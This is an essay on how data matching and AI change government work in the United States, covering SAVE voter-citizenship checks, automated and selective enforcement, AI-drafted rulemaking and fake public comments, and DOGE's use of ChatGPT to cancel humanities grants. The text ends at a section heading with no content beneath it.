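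SAVE makes fewer mistakes of this kind because it also uses Social Security numbers. More of its errors come from outdated records. The Social Security Administration often records whether people were citizens when they applied for a number, and many who became citizens later never told the agency. The D.C. Circuit pointed to two naturalised citizens whose Social Security records still listed them as noncitizens.

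The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published the first systematic study of SAVE's accuracy in December 2026. SAVE flagged 0.018 percent of the voters it checked, and 22 percent of those flagged turned out to be citizens (Stella, 2026, *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens*). If both figures held for 200 million voters, SAVE would flag about 36,000 people, including roughly 8,000 citizens. It would wrongly flag about one citizen in 25,000, a far lower rate than in the invented example.

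The true error rate is probably higher, because researchers can count a flag as wrong only if someone proves it. A citizen who ignores the letter, or never gets it, still looks like a noncitizen. Local figures vary a lot. The Texas Tribune and ProPublica reported that 12 of 84 flagged voters in Denton County, Texas, proved their citizenship. In Travis County, which includes Austin, the state had already verified 65 of 97 flagged voters as citizens, according to The Washington Times (2026).

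The consequences of a flag depend on how officials respond to it. Texas gives flagged voters 30 days to reply, and a spokesperson for its secretary of state told The Texas Tribune that the process was working when citizens proved their status. Anthony Nel, who was born in South Africa and became a US citizen more than a decade ago, temporarily lost his registration in Denton while waiting for a new passport. In April 2026 the Texas secretary of state wrote to the immigration agency about the system's accuracy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some other states suspend a registration immediately.

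The Bipartisan Policy Center concluded that SAVE "performs poorly" as the only test of citizenship but is still valuable as a first screen, according to *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026). SAVE can confirm most voters' citizenship in bulk, without asking for papers that many citizens don't have readily available, and leave officials a short list to check themselves. That is a good reason to use it, provided that officials do check the people on the list.

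### Before and after the November elections

National politicians were less careful with the numbers than the think tank. In December 2025 Harmeet Dhillon, the head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, announced that the department had found several thousand noncitizens registered to vote. The department would not say whether it had confirmed any of them, according to NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025). In July 2026 DHS said it had found about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia. *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* (Groves, 2026) reported that most had applied to register but were still "pending", so they had never been on the rolls.

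Prosecutors found even fewer cases. *Inside Trump's Failed Hunt For Noncitizen Voters* (Fifield, 2026) describes an email from Joe Teirab, the second most senior federal prosecutor in Minnesota and a former Republican candidate for Congress. When officials in Washington demanded a progress report within hours, he replied that agents had subpoenaed records on about 130 people and referred one for prosecution. He called the whole process "dysfunctional".

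The Census Bureau also studied, for the first time, whether individual voters had been eligible in a particular election (Richer, 2026, *The Census Bureau's Unorthodox Foray Into Voter Roll Investigations*). The president ordered DHS to send states lists of eligible citizens. A judge in Massachusetts blocked the order, but the Supreme Court let it proceed on 24 August in *Trump v. California*. Supporters say the lists would keep the federal government from helping to deliver postal ballots to noncitizens, and states do not have to use the lists (Lucas, 2026, *Will Supreme Court Ruling Make It Harder for Noncitizens to Vote?*).

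On 22 June a district judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, ruled that the expanded SAVE violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, and ordered the government to dismantle it. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend her ruling, partly because the government had raised its main arguments only after losing. Judge Gregory Katsas dissented because he thought the late arguments deserved a hearing in a case about an important programme, which Congress had mandated to help officials decide who is eligible to vote and receive benefits. On 25 September the Supreme Court, over three dissents, let the expanded SAVE continue during the appeal.

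By then it was too late to remove many voters before the midterms, because federal law forbids systematic removals within 90 days of an election (Votebeat, *Why the Supreme Court’s latest pro-Trump ruling is unlikely to affect the*, 2026). Five weeks before the vote, News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) found no purges large enough to make a meaningful difference. Stella, whose outlet was founded by a Democratic election lawyer, reported afterwards that the administration had tried to get states to throw out thousands of ballots but had mostly failed, partly because courts rejected its efforts.

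The 90-day limit expired with the election, so states can again run their whole rolls through SAVE while the appeal continues. The Bipartisan Policy Center would prefer Congress to adapt a system that the Social Security Administration has run since 2004, which states use to verify new voters who register with a Social Security number. A statute would make it harder for one president to change the system's purpose, and states could check citizenship without sending their rolls to the department that carries out deportations. The adapted system would still depend on Social Security's citizenship records, so officials would have to check flagged voters themselves.

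## What changes when enforcement is automated?

A list of suspected violators, such as voters flagged by SAVE, has no effect until somebody acts on it. Finding violations used to take so much work that governments pursued only a small share of them. AI and joined databases make violations easier to find, so a government could try to punish every one. It could also pick a person and then search for something he has done wrong.

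### Laws that assume most people get away with it

The speed limit on Interstate 270 in suburban Maryland is 55 miles per hour. In *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, Van Doren writes that anyone who drove that slowly would risk being hit from behind. He suggests calling the combination of strict laws and limited enforcement "optimal hypocrisy". The activists who wanted a strict rule get one, and other people can tolerate it because the police mostly don't enforce it.

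Legislatures may also set penalties high because they expect most violations to go unpunished. Suppose a legislature wants speeding to cost a driver $2 a trip on average, and the police catch one speeding trip in a hundred. It would set the fine at $200. If cameras then caught every speeding trip, the average cost would rise to $200 without any change in the law. Few legislators calculate penalties this way, but Rozenshtein argues that Congress set harsh penalties on the understanding that prosecutors would concentrate on serious cases. Punishing every violation would make the law much more severe than Congress intended.

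American courts have mostly let the executive decide when not to enforce a law. The main precedent is the Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Death-row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, because it had approved them only for medical purposes. The agency refused, and the justices held that courts should presume they cannot review such a refusal. They reasoned that an agency has to judge whether a violation is worth its limited resources, and that it usually coerces no one by declining to act. Congress can override the presumption by writing enforcement priorities into the statute. The justices left open what would happen if an agency's policy amounted to abandoning its duties.

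Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but rejected the presumption. He would have deferred to an agency only when it was "choosing how to allocate finite enforcement resources". Automation weakens that justification, because an agency that can check one more case at almost no cost can't claim it lacked the resources. *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025) argues that the Supreme Court has been inconsistent about how far the power not to enforce extends.

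A president can suspend a law he dislikes by declining to enforce it. For about a year from January 2025, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce a law that banned the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court had upheld the law that same month.

### Mercy, forbearance and juries

Discretion also lets officials show mercy. A police officer who stops a speeding car and finds a woman in labour inside will probably wave it on, and the law often excuses a violation that prevents a greater harm. But designers of an automated system have to decide in advance how it will respond to every situation, as Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) point out in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*. If the designers did not think of women in labour, the driver gets a ticket and has to appeal. Hartzog and colleagues recommend that a government that automates one stage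 of enforcement deliberately keep people, and some inefficiency, in the other stages.

Forbearance means choosing not to use a power against anyone in a particular group. From 2013 to 2018, the Justice Department mostly left alone cannabis businesses that were legal under state law, although federal law banned them. States could therefore try legalisation without Congress's agreement.

Jurors can also refuse to enforce a law. In jury nullification, a jury acquits someone it believes to be guilty because it thinks the law or the punishment is wrong, and the prosecution cannot appeal. When English law made it a capital crime to steal goods worth 40 shillings from a house, juries often valued the goods at 39. In the 1850s some northern US juries would not convict people who had helped fugitive slaves escape. But white southern juries also acquitted white men who had murdered Black people, so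 whether nullification is just depends on the jurors. Automated enforcement mostly bypasses juries, since states usually treat a camera ticket as a civil violation that never goes before a jury.

Hartzog and colleagues also worry that perfect enforcement would make civil disobedience impossible, and cite Henry David Thoreau and Martin Luther King. Both men broke the law openly, so better detection would not have stopped them. Better detection would have been much more dangerous for the families who hid fugitive slaves.

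### A duty to enforce everything?

The Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". No president has had enough staff to enforce every law, so courts have accepted that the executive must choose which violations to pursue. Rozenshtein argues that once AI removes the staff shortage, a president could read the clause as permission to enforce every law fully. A president could go further and claim that the clause requires full enforcement, since Congress wrote the laws and there is no longer an excuse for ignoring any of them. Rozenshtein imagines a system that identifies everyone who has overstayed a visa and issues an order against each one for immigration officers to carry out. Treating identical violations identically might satisfy the constitutional guarantee of equal protection better than human judgment does.

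The Supreme Court has not read the clause as a duty of this kind. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), it refused by eight votes to one to let two states sue for more immigration arrests. The majority noted that no administration had ever had the resources to arrest everyone the law covers, but it also said that enforcement choices involve public safety and foreign policy. AI would not remove those considerations. Even if a system flagged everyone who overstayed a visa, officials would still have to choose whom to arrest, because detention space and court staff would remain limited. The immigration courts had more than three million cases waiting in 2025.

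Total enforcement is more realistic if officials can impose the penalty by changing a database record. In the spring of 2025, immigration officials ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through an FBI database of criminal records and got roughly 6,400 matches. They terminated the electronic records of thousands of the matched students, which put their right to stay in doubt. The matches included arrests that had never led to a conviction. One Japanese student at Brigham Young University had only speeding tickets and a fishing citation, according to his lawyer. Dozens of judges issued temporary orders against the terminations, and in late April the government began restoring the records. This was ordinary data matching, and nobody showed that it involved AI.

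### The case for treating everyone alike

Justice Robert Jackson argued for uniform enforcement in a 1949 Supreme Court opinion. He wrote that officials who can apply a bad rule to only a few people can avoid the punishment from voters that would follow if they had to apply it to everyone. President Ulysses Grant had made a similar point in 1869, when he promised to enforce all laws because, he said, strict enforcement was the surest way to get bad ones repealed.

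Uniform enforcement could also reduce bias. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) used location data from 222,838 Florida drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft to measure their speeds. At the same speed, the police were 24 to 33 percent more likely to cite a minority driver than a white one. The study found no discernible difference in how the two groups drove, and minority drivers also paid higher fines, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025). A summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago suggests that speed cameras could reduce this kind of selective enforcement. *Man vs. Machine*, a study of Lafayette, Louisiana, found that tickets from police officers were significantly more likely than tickets from cameras to go to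 Black drivers and to women.

Cameras do not remove every disparity. Chicago has spread its cameras roughly evenly among Black, Latino and white neighbourhoods, yet The Wire's *Traffic Cameras in Chicago Disproportionately Ticket Black and Latino Motorists* reports that they ticket Black and Latino drivers more. One explanation is that some neighbourhoods have wider roads that encourage speeding. The same fine also punishes some people more than others. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2023), a report by the Fines and Fees Justice Center, which campaigns against such fines, points out that drivers with money can pay and forget about it, while those without it face further penalties and sometimes years in court. These are good reasons to redesign roads and scale fines to income, but weaker reasons to go back to officers who treat drivers differently at the same speed.

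### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

Uniform enforcement requires somebody to define a violation precisely enough for a computer to apply. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested how hard this is with a speed limit. They gave 52 programmers the same data on a car's speed during an hour-long commute and the limits along the route. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks to write a program that issued mock tickets. Some had to apply the letter of the law, others had to apply its intent, and a third group received a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked.

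Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the number of tickets ranged from none at all to one for every reading above the speed limit. Hartzog and colleagues later wrote that a typical driver could have received more than 500 tickets in the hour, on a route that never had more than two police cars.

Much of the difference came from how the programmers counted offences. Suppose a car records its speed every second and stays over the limit for eight minutes. One programmer counts a single offence and another counts 480. If the car recorded its speed twice a second, the second programmer would issue 960 tickets for the same drive. The programmers also had to decide whether to allow a margin above the limit. The experimenters had found that hills could push the car over the limit even with cruise control set to it.

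The students were not lawyers, and no city would send someone 500 tickets for one commute, but the experiment used about the simplest law there is. The Berkman Klein Center's *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), by Ben Green and colleagues, describes similar trouble when programmers and legal experts work together. It found that the gap between the two disciplines leads to errors, misunderstandings and distortions of policy.

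A police officer can decide case by case how far over the speed limit a driver may go without a fine, but an automated system applies the same margin to everyone. In 2021 Chicago lowered its margin for camera fines from ten miles per hour to six, which greatly increased ticketing without any new cameras. A legislature could set such margins openly, which would be fairer than leaving them to each officer. If it does not, a programmer or a contractor will set them, and drivers may never learn that someone chose them.

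### How people respond

Cameras change how people drive. *Data Enforced* (2021) found that at 29 camera sites in Washington, D.C., the share of passing cars that got a ticket fell from 1.18 percent in the first month to 0.79 percent after a year, though some drivers may have learned only where the cameras were. *Speeding into the Future* cites a study of nearby Montgomery County, where drivers were 62 percent less likely to drive more than ten miles per hour over the speed limit on roads with cameras. It also reports that Washington's cameras issued over 580,000 speeding tickets in 2013, while the city's police issued about 80,000.

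People have not reacted quite as Grant and Jackson expected. Van Doren reviews a field experiment in which Oliver Browne and colleagues worked with the city of Fresno, California, to test automated enforcement of its limits on when people could water their lawns. Water meters that reported automatically raised the share of households fined from about 0.1 percent to 14 percent. Violations fell by 17 percent, but complaints rose more than tenfold and the city cancelled the programme. Traffic cameras have met similar opposition. Smart Cities Dive counted 11 states that had banned or restricted them by July 2021. In Arlington, Texas, 59 percent of voters supported a ban on red-light cameras, which left the rule against running red lights in place.

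Automated enforcement is spreading again in some cities. Streetsblog USA's *Automated Enforcement* reports that Sacramento began using AI cameras on buses in 2025 to catch cars in bike lanes, with warnings first and tickets from June. Chicago announced citywide cameras for bus and bike lanes in October 2026, Streetsblog USA reports. Residents who dislike the cameras can vote them out, as Arlington residents did. But foreign students and other immigrants without citizenship cannot vote, so strict enforcement against them puts little direct pressure on legislators to change the law.

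### Choosing the person first

In 1940, Attorney General Robert Jackson warned federal prosecutors against "picking the man and then searching the law books". The law covered so many crimes, he said, that a prosecutor could find at least a technical violation by almost anyone. Nixon's White House had the names of his opponents but could not get the IRS to look for violations by them.

Recent mortgage cases are the clearest American example. Bill Pulte directs the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the companies behind a large share of US mortgages. In 2025 he asked the Justice Department to investigate several people the president had attacked, including Senator Adam Schiff, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, and Letitia James, the New York attorney general, who had sued Trump for fraud. The allegations mostly concerned which home they had described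 as their main residence, because borrowers can get a lower interest rate on a main residence.

Pulte has said that he would pursue mortgage fraud by members of either party. But in September 2025 ProPublica found that three members of Trump's cabinet had also described more than one home as their main residence on mortgage documents. They denied wrongdoing. *Bill Pulte Scrutinized Mortgages of Todd Blanche* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Pulte had also examined the mortgages of Blanche, then the second most senior official at the Justice Department, while they were arguing over these investigations. Some officials thought Pulte wanted information to pressure Blanche to move faster. If they were right, records that could embarrass opponents could also be used to pressure an official who was slow to act on them.

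A grand jury indicted James in October 2025. A judge dismissed the case the next month because the prosecutor who obtained the indictment was not lawfully in office. The judge did not decide whether the government had singled James out. In December two more grand juries, made up of ordinary citizens, declined to indict her, although grand juries almost always approve charges.

The case against Cook continued after the Supreme Court let her stay in office. On 5 August 2026 the White House told her that the president was again considering removing her, because she had described homes in both Michigan and Georgia as her primary residence and later listed the Georgia home for rent. Her lawyer replied in *Response by Governor Lisa D. Cook to August 5, 2026, Notice* (Lowell, 2026) that she had never committed fraud and that the White House was relying entirely on Pulte's untested allegations. In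 October Trump set up a three-member committee to look into the allegations, according to a CBS report excerpted in *Trump to Probe Allegations of Mortgage Fraud by Fed Gov Cook* (LampLighter, 2026).

Nobody has shown that AI was involved in these cases. Fannie Mae announced in May 2025 that it would use software from the data company Palantir to detect mortgage fraud, but no public evidence links that software to the referrals. When a reporter asked Pulte how he came to accuse Cook, he declined to explain "our sources and methods". His agency's inspector general might have been able to find out. *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him* (Kurtz, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 Pulte moved to cut that office's budget by more than 60 percent, after it had been involved in an investigation of him.

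### Visas and speech

In March 2025 immigration officers arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University whose visa the State Department had revoked. A year earlier she had co-written an article in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to the war in Gaza. The Department of Homeland Security said she had supported Hamas, but the judge who ordered her release in May said the government had offered no evidence against her except the article.

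University teachers' groups sued over this and similar arrests. The government denied having a policy of deporting people for their opinions, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said a visa was a privilege that he could withdraw from people who came to cause disruption. After a trial, Judge William Young, a Reagan appointee, ruled in September 2025 that officials had targeted noncitizens mainly for pro-Palestinian speech protected by the First Amendment.

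Axios reported in March that the State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. At trial, though, an immigration official testified that his office had moved human analysts from other duties to look through more than 5,000 names, mostly from a website that profiles critics of Israel, and that they had written reports on 100 to 200 people. Judge Young did not find that AI had chosen anyone. But a language model could draft reports on all 5,000 in a day without taking analysts off other work.

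### Why selective-prosecution claims rarely succeed

People who think the government has singled them out for prosecution can ask a court to dismiss the charges. *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) shows why this seldom works. Black defendants charged with federal crack cocaine offences in Los Angeles pointed out that the defendants in all 24 such cases their public defenders' office had closed in 1991 were Black. The Supreme Court held that this evidence did not entitle them even to see the prosecutors' files.

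Judges presume that prosecutors act properly. To win a claim of selective prosecution, a defendant must show that the decision to prosecute had a discriminatory effect and was made for a discriminatory reason, such as race, religion or the exercise of free speech. To see the prosecutors' files, the defendant must first produce some evidence that they spared people in a similar position who did not share that characteristic, but the best evidence of that is often in the files. The justices set the bar high because otherwise any defendant could delay a trial by demanding to know how prosecutors choose their cases.

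A prosecution is not unlawful merely because the people prosecuted are critics of the government. *Wayte v. United States* (1985) arose after hundreds of thousands of young men failed to register for a possible military draft. The government prosecuted only a few, who had either written to say they would not register or been reported by others. Many of them were protesters. The Supreme Court accepted that the government had chosen them because they were easy to find, not because they had protested. Automated detection weakens that defence, because a government that can easily find everyone who breaks a law has to give another reason for prosecuting its critics.

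Immigrants who are in the country unlawfully have even less protection. In *Reno v. American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee* (1999), the Supreme Court held that they generally cannot resist deportation by arguing that the government chose them for their political views, though it left room for an exception in "outrageous" cases.

Scholars at Lawfare ask whether AI in the executive branch requires fundamentally rethinking these rules. An automated system might make selective enforcement easier to prove, because it can keep a record of everyone it flagged. Suppose it flags 10,000 borrowers, half of them Democrats, and officials refer ten for prosecution, all Democrats. A random choice would produce that result about one time in a thousand. Officials might reply that they chose famous people to deter others, and a court could then check how many famous Republicans were on the list. But the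 government holds the list, and under *Armstrong* a defendant would usually need evidence of whom the government had spared before a court would let him see the list.

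## What happens to public rulemaking when AI drafts and repeals rules?

The US Congress often writes laws in general terms and leaves agencies to settle details, such as how often an airline must inspect its engines. The resulting regulations bind people just as statutes do, although nobody elected the officials who write them. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 therefore requires agencies to follow a public procedure, called rulemaking, and explain their decisions when they write, change or repeal most regulations.

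### How an agency makes a rule

An agency first publishes a proposed rule and explains its reasons. Courts have long held that it must also disclose the important facts and data behind the proposal, as Ascher explains in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*. Publication and disclosure warn the people affected and let them check the agency's evidence. Anyone may then send comments, usually for 30 to 60 days, so the agency hears facts and objections its own staff may have missed.

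The agency must answer significant comments, roughly those that would give it a reason to change the rule if correct. Its answers go into the preamble, a long explanation that accompanies the final rule. Most rules take effect at least 30 days later, and people they harm can sue. A court judges the rule mainly by the reasons in the preamble, so an agency that ignored a serious objection may lose.

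Most of the comments on the Schedule Policy/Career rule opposed it. The Office of Personnel Management could adopt the rule anyway, because a comment period is not a vote, but it still had to respond. When many commenters argued that the rule violated the civil service laws, the office answered with several pages of legal history. It even replied to commenter 34947 about the meaning of a 1988 Supreme Court case. Anyone who challenges the rule in court can attack those answers.

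Rulemaking also limits how much an agency can do. A complex rule can take lawyers, economists and engineers years to write, so a president who wants to repeal thousands of rules has had to choose which are worth the effort.

### A tool for finding rules to repeal

In July 2025 The Washington Post reported on a DOGE presentation about an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool". According to the excerpt in The Jackpot's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*, the tool would review about 200,000 federal regulations and identify those the law no longer required. DOGE estimated that about 100,000 could be eliminated. Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* adds that agencies had until 1 September to finish their own lists, so DOGE gave its estimate before it had those lists.

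According to the presentation, the tool had already made decisions on 1,083 sections of regulations at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and had written all the recent repeals at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. HUD records describe a tool called SweetREX, named after the DOGE associate Christopher Sweet, which may be the same program or a related one. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that SweetREX would analyse every HUD regulation and recommend whether to keep it, delete it or delete part of it. Lawyers would review the recommendations, and the staff responsible for each programme would decide. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) reports that the criteria for deletion included limiting innovation and imposing costs on private businesses, though almost any safety rule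 imposes costs on somebody.

DOGE told HUD staff to treat the proposed eliminations as "the default case" and to enter their reasons in a spreadsheet if they disagreed. Staff who agreed apparently didn't have to write anything, even though the law requires an agency to give reasons for repealing a rule.

The Daily Beast reported that a HUD employee told the Post the tool had made several errors, including wrongly finding that a regulation went beyond its statute. HUD replied that the technology was meant to supplement its staff's judgment, not replace it. Such errors matter because in April 2025 Trump told agencies to repeal clearly unlawful regulations without public comment wherever the "good cause" exception allowed it. If an agency relied on a false finding that a rule was unlawful, it might skip the comment period in which an outsider could have pointed out the mistake.

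SweetREX would also read the public's comments. DOGE estimated that the tool could review more than 100,000 comments in 2.4 hours, compared with about 36 hours for staff. To finish in 36 hours, one person would have to read a comment every 1.3 seconds. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that reviewing comments often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted to issue quickly.

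It is unclear how much agencies used the tool. HUD does not list it in its AI inventory, and FedScoop's source could not tell from the records whether HUD had repealed anything based on the tool's output. Staff from the Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were on a call about it in August 2025, according to a WIRED article excerpted in beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*. The Treasury has since reported its own tool, which can identify rules for repeal and draft the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026).

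### A draft in twenty minutes

The Transportation Department planned to use a language model to write new rules as well. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that more than 100 of the department's staff had attended a demonstration of drafting with Google's Gemini. The presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. "We want good enough," the department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, said, according to notes of a meeting. He said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and wanted rules to be ready for White House review within 30 days of the first idea.

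At the demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it did not contain the text of the regulation. The presenter was not worried about mistakes, which staff could correct, and reportedly called most of what goes into a preamble "word salad". Preambles contain the reasons the agency will have to defend, though they are often padded. The law professor Bridget Dooling, whom Ascher quotes, said, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." Officials who have to write out the case for a rule sometimes find a flaw in it.

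The plan also depended on enough experts to check the drafts, but the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return, including more than 100 lawyers. By January it had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published. Two senior technology officials elsewhere in the administration doubted the department's claim that it was leading a wider effort, and one called the claim marketing.

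Models have improved since that demonstration and will probably leave out less. But Broughel (2026) argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that unless agencies' incentives change, even AI that drafts well may give them better-looking justifications without better decisions. A well-written preamble used to be some evidence that capable people had spent time on a rule, but it is now much weaker evidence.

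Readers usually cannot tell which preambles AI helped to write. Dooling writes that agencies use AI to write regulations but do not acknowledge it in specific cases (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). The federal inventory lists AI tools but not the rules they helped to produce. Mintz (2025) describes a lawsuit seeking records of AI use in rulemaking from HUD, the personnel office and two other agencies, which had not answered requests made that summer.

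Agencies have never had to name the employees who wrote a rule or say whether an industry group supplied some of the wording. Courts accept this because of the presumption of regularity, the assumption that officials did their jobs properly unless clear evidence shows otherwise. Dooling thinks the secrecy was tolerable while people could reasonably assume that agencies controlled the writing, but that contractors weakened this assumption and AI has destroyed it.

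### Comments from people who never wrote them

Fake comments were common before language models could write convincing ones. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, a set of rules that stopped internet providers from blocking websites or charging for faster access to them. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, according to Arbel (2021). The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reports that about 8.5 million came from a secret campaign paid for by the largest broadband companies, and that many of those used real people's names without permission. One college student in California apparently submitted another 7.7 million opposing the repeal. The commission repealed the rules and said it did not decide by counting comments.

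Many of those fakes were easy to spot because they repeated the same sentences. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early language model to write 1,001 different comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments the federal government received on the proposal. People who tried to tell them apart from real comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the government which comments were his.

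Southern California's air quality agency received more than 20,000 comments in 2025 opposing a proposal to phase out gas appliances. A Los Angeles Times investigation carried by Government Technology found that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that sells an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. The board rejected the proposal by seven votes to five, according to Canary Media. When staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written the comments, CleanTechnica (2026) reports. Three denials do not show that most of the comments were fake, and nobody knows whether the comments changed any votes. The vote would have tied if one member had switched sides to support the proposal, and members had no quick way to tell how many of the supposed senders really objected.

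Agencies are also using AI to read public comments. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. The Transportation Department uses AI agents to sort comments by topic and sentiment. Sorting by topic helps staff find arguments, but counting supporters is less useful because the count has no legal force and is easy to fake.

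### What a comment period can still test

If a comment gives evidence that an agency used the wrong accident figures, the agency has to fix them or explain why they are right, whether a person or a machine wrote the comment. But a comment describing what happened to the writer is useful only if the writer exists. So a comment period can still test an agency's reasoning and evidence, but it has become a poor way to learn what people feel or have experienced, unless the agency checks who the commenters are.

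Public comment tests an agency's reasoning only if somebody at the agency considers the objections. Suppose an agency gets 100,000 comments, 20 of which raise a problem serious enough to defeat the rule. If staff check the AI's work by reading a random 1,000 comments, they have only about an 18 percent chance of seeing any of the 20. Ascher suggests testing the AI on past rulemakings, where staff have already read every comment, and checking its summaries against the comments that staff independently consider important. He accepts that a thorough check may take as much work as reading the comments, and thinks agencies perhaps shouldn't use AI in those cases.

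AI could also make it much easier to obstruct a rule. A company that opposes one could generate thousands of plausible technical objections, and the agency would have to work out which were significant. If it missed a significant one, it could lose a court challenge to the rule, so even an agency that distrusted AI might have to use it to keep up.

The same technology could help people who have rarely taken part. A trade association can pay lawyers to read a 500-page proposal, but a tenants' group or a small clinic usually can't. A language model can find the ten pages that affect them, explain them and help turn their experience into a comment the agency has to answer. Making it easier to comment would reduce the advantage that, as Bagley complained, procedure gives organised groups. Even Skerry, who opposes agencies' use of AI at every stage of rulemaking in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a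 memo for the consumer group Public Citizen, would not stop members of the public from using it to write or edit their comments.

There is also a good case for using AI to review old rules. Agencies spend most of their effort on new ones, and outdated requirements can survive for decades because nobody has time to look for them. In 2020 the health department used AI to search its regulations for broken cross-references and similar errors, and corrected many of them. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, recommends using AI to find outdated or redundant rules. A panel at the National Academy of Public Administration similarly argues for using text analysis to find duplicates. Such searches do not have to assume that a rule should go. DOGE could have asked its tool for the best argument for keeping each regulation as well as for deleting it.

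### What a judge would need to see

When the personnel office proposed the Schedule Policy/Career rule, Ascher's organisation, Governing for Impact, asked whether the office had used AI to develop it. The group also asked which product the office had used and how it had chosen it, what staff had entered and what the product had produced, how staff had used and checked the results, and whether anyone outside the agency had taken part.

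A judge would have reasons to want the same information. An official who asks a language model for the strongest reasons to repeal a rule will get a persuasive answer whether or not repeal is wise. The judge could see from the prompt what the official had asked for, and from the saved outputs whether staff changed anything. If AI summarised the comments, the judge would need the originals and any test results to check whether the agency had missed an important objection. Dan Berkovitz, a former commissioner at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, told a panel reported by Government Executive (2025) that challengers might also ask who had influenced the model and whether an industry had paid for it.

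Agencies can reply that they do not normally have to disclose internal drafts or a junior lawyer's advice. If every prompt became public, officials might stop asking a model to criticise their own proposals, which is one of its better uses. Ascher concedes that the law may not require disclosure of every use. But agencies already have to explain the assumptions behind the computer models they rely on. The argument for treating a language model the same way is strong when it selected the rule, supplied a fact or summarised the comments, and weak when it only tidied a paragraph.

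An agency could easily save its AI prompts and outputs. But people who challenge a rule must know that AI was involved before they can ask for those records, and the presumption of regularity makes the records hard to get on suspicion alone.

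## Can courts review and stop executive action carried out with AI?

In a case about cancelled grants, the plaintiffs obtained the AI prompts and outputs, along with sworn testimony from the man who typed the prompts. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, the federal agency that funds historians, museums and archives, ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. It had never cancelled so many at once. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, federal judge Colleen McMahon's ruling of 7 May 2026, describes how the grants were cancelled.

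### One question for every grant

Outside experts normally review applications to the endowment, a council of private citizens advises on them, and the chair decides. An official who had worked there for about twenty years could remember the agency cancelling only a couple of grants.

In early 2025 the endowment's staff rated Biden-era grants as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for their links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that President Trump had told agencies to stop funding. On 12 March two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the endowment's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or on grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "gay" and "equality", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

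Fox then used ChatGPT to find reasons for cancelling grants that the staff had marked "not applicable". He pasted in each short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He required a response that began with yes or no and gave an explanation in under 120 characters. The spreadsheet of descriptions and answers had about 1,160 rows. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The answer was yes for restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for digitising old Boston Pops concerts. It was also yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, but no for one for veterans in West Texas.

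The endowment's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare projects whose listed rationale showed no connection to DEI, but added that it was "your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. Fox sent most of the notices the next day from an address outside the endowment, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. Only about 40 Biden-era grants survived.

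One person spending two minutes on each grant description could have read them all in a working week, so DOGE hardly needed AI for speed. ChatGPT mainly gave DOGE a written reason for cancelling grants that the endowment's own staff had not flagged.

### What the judge decided

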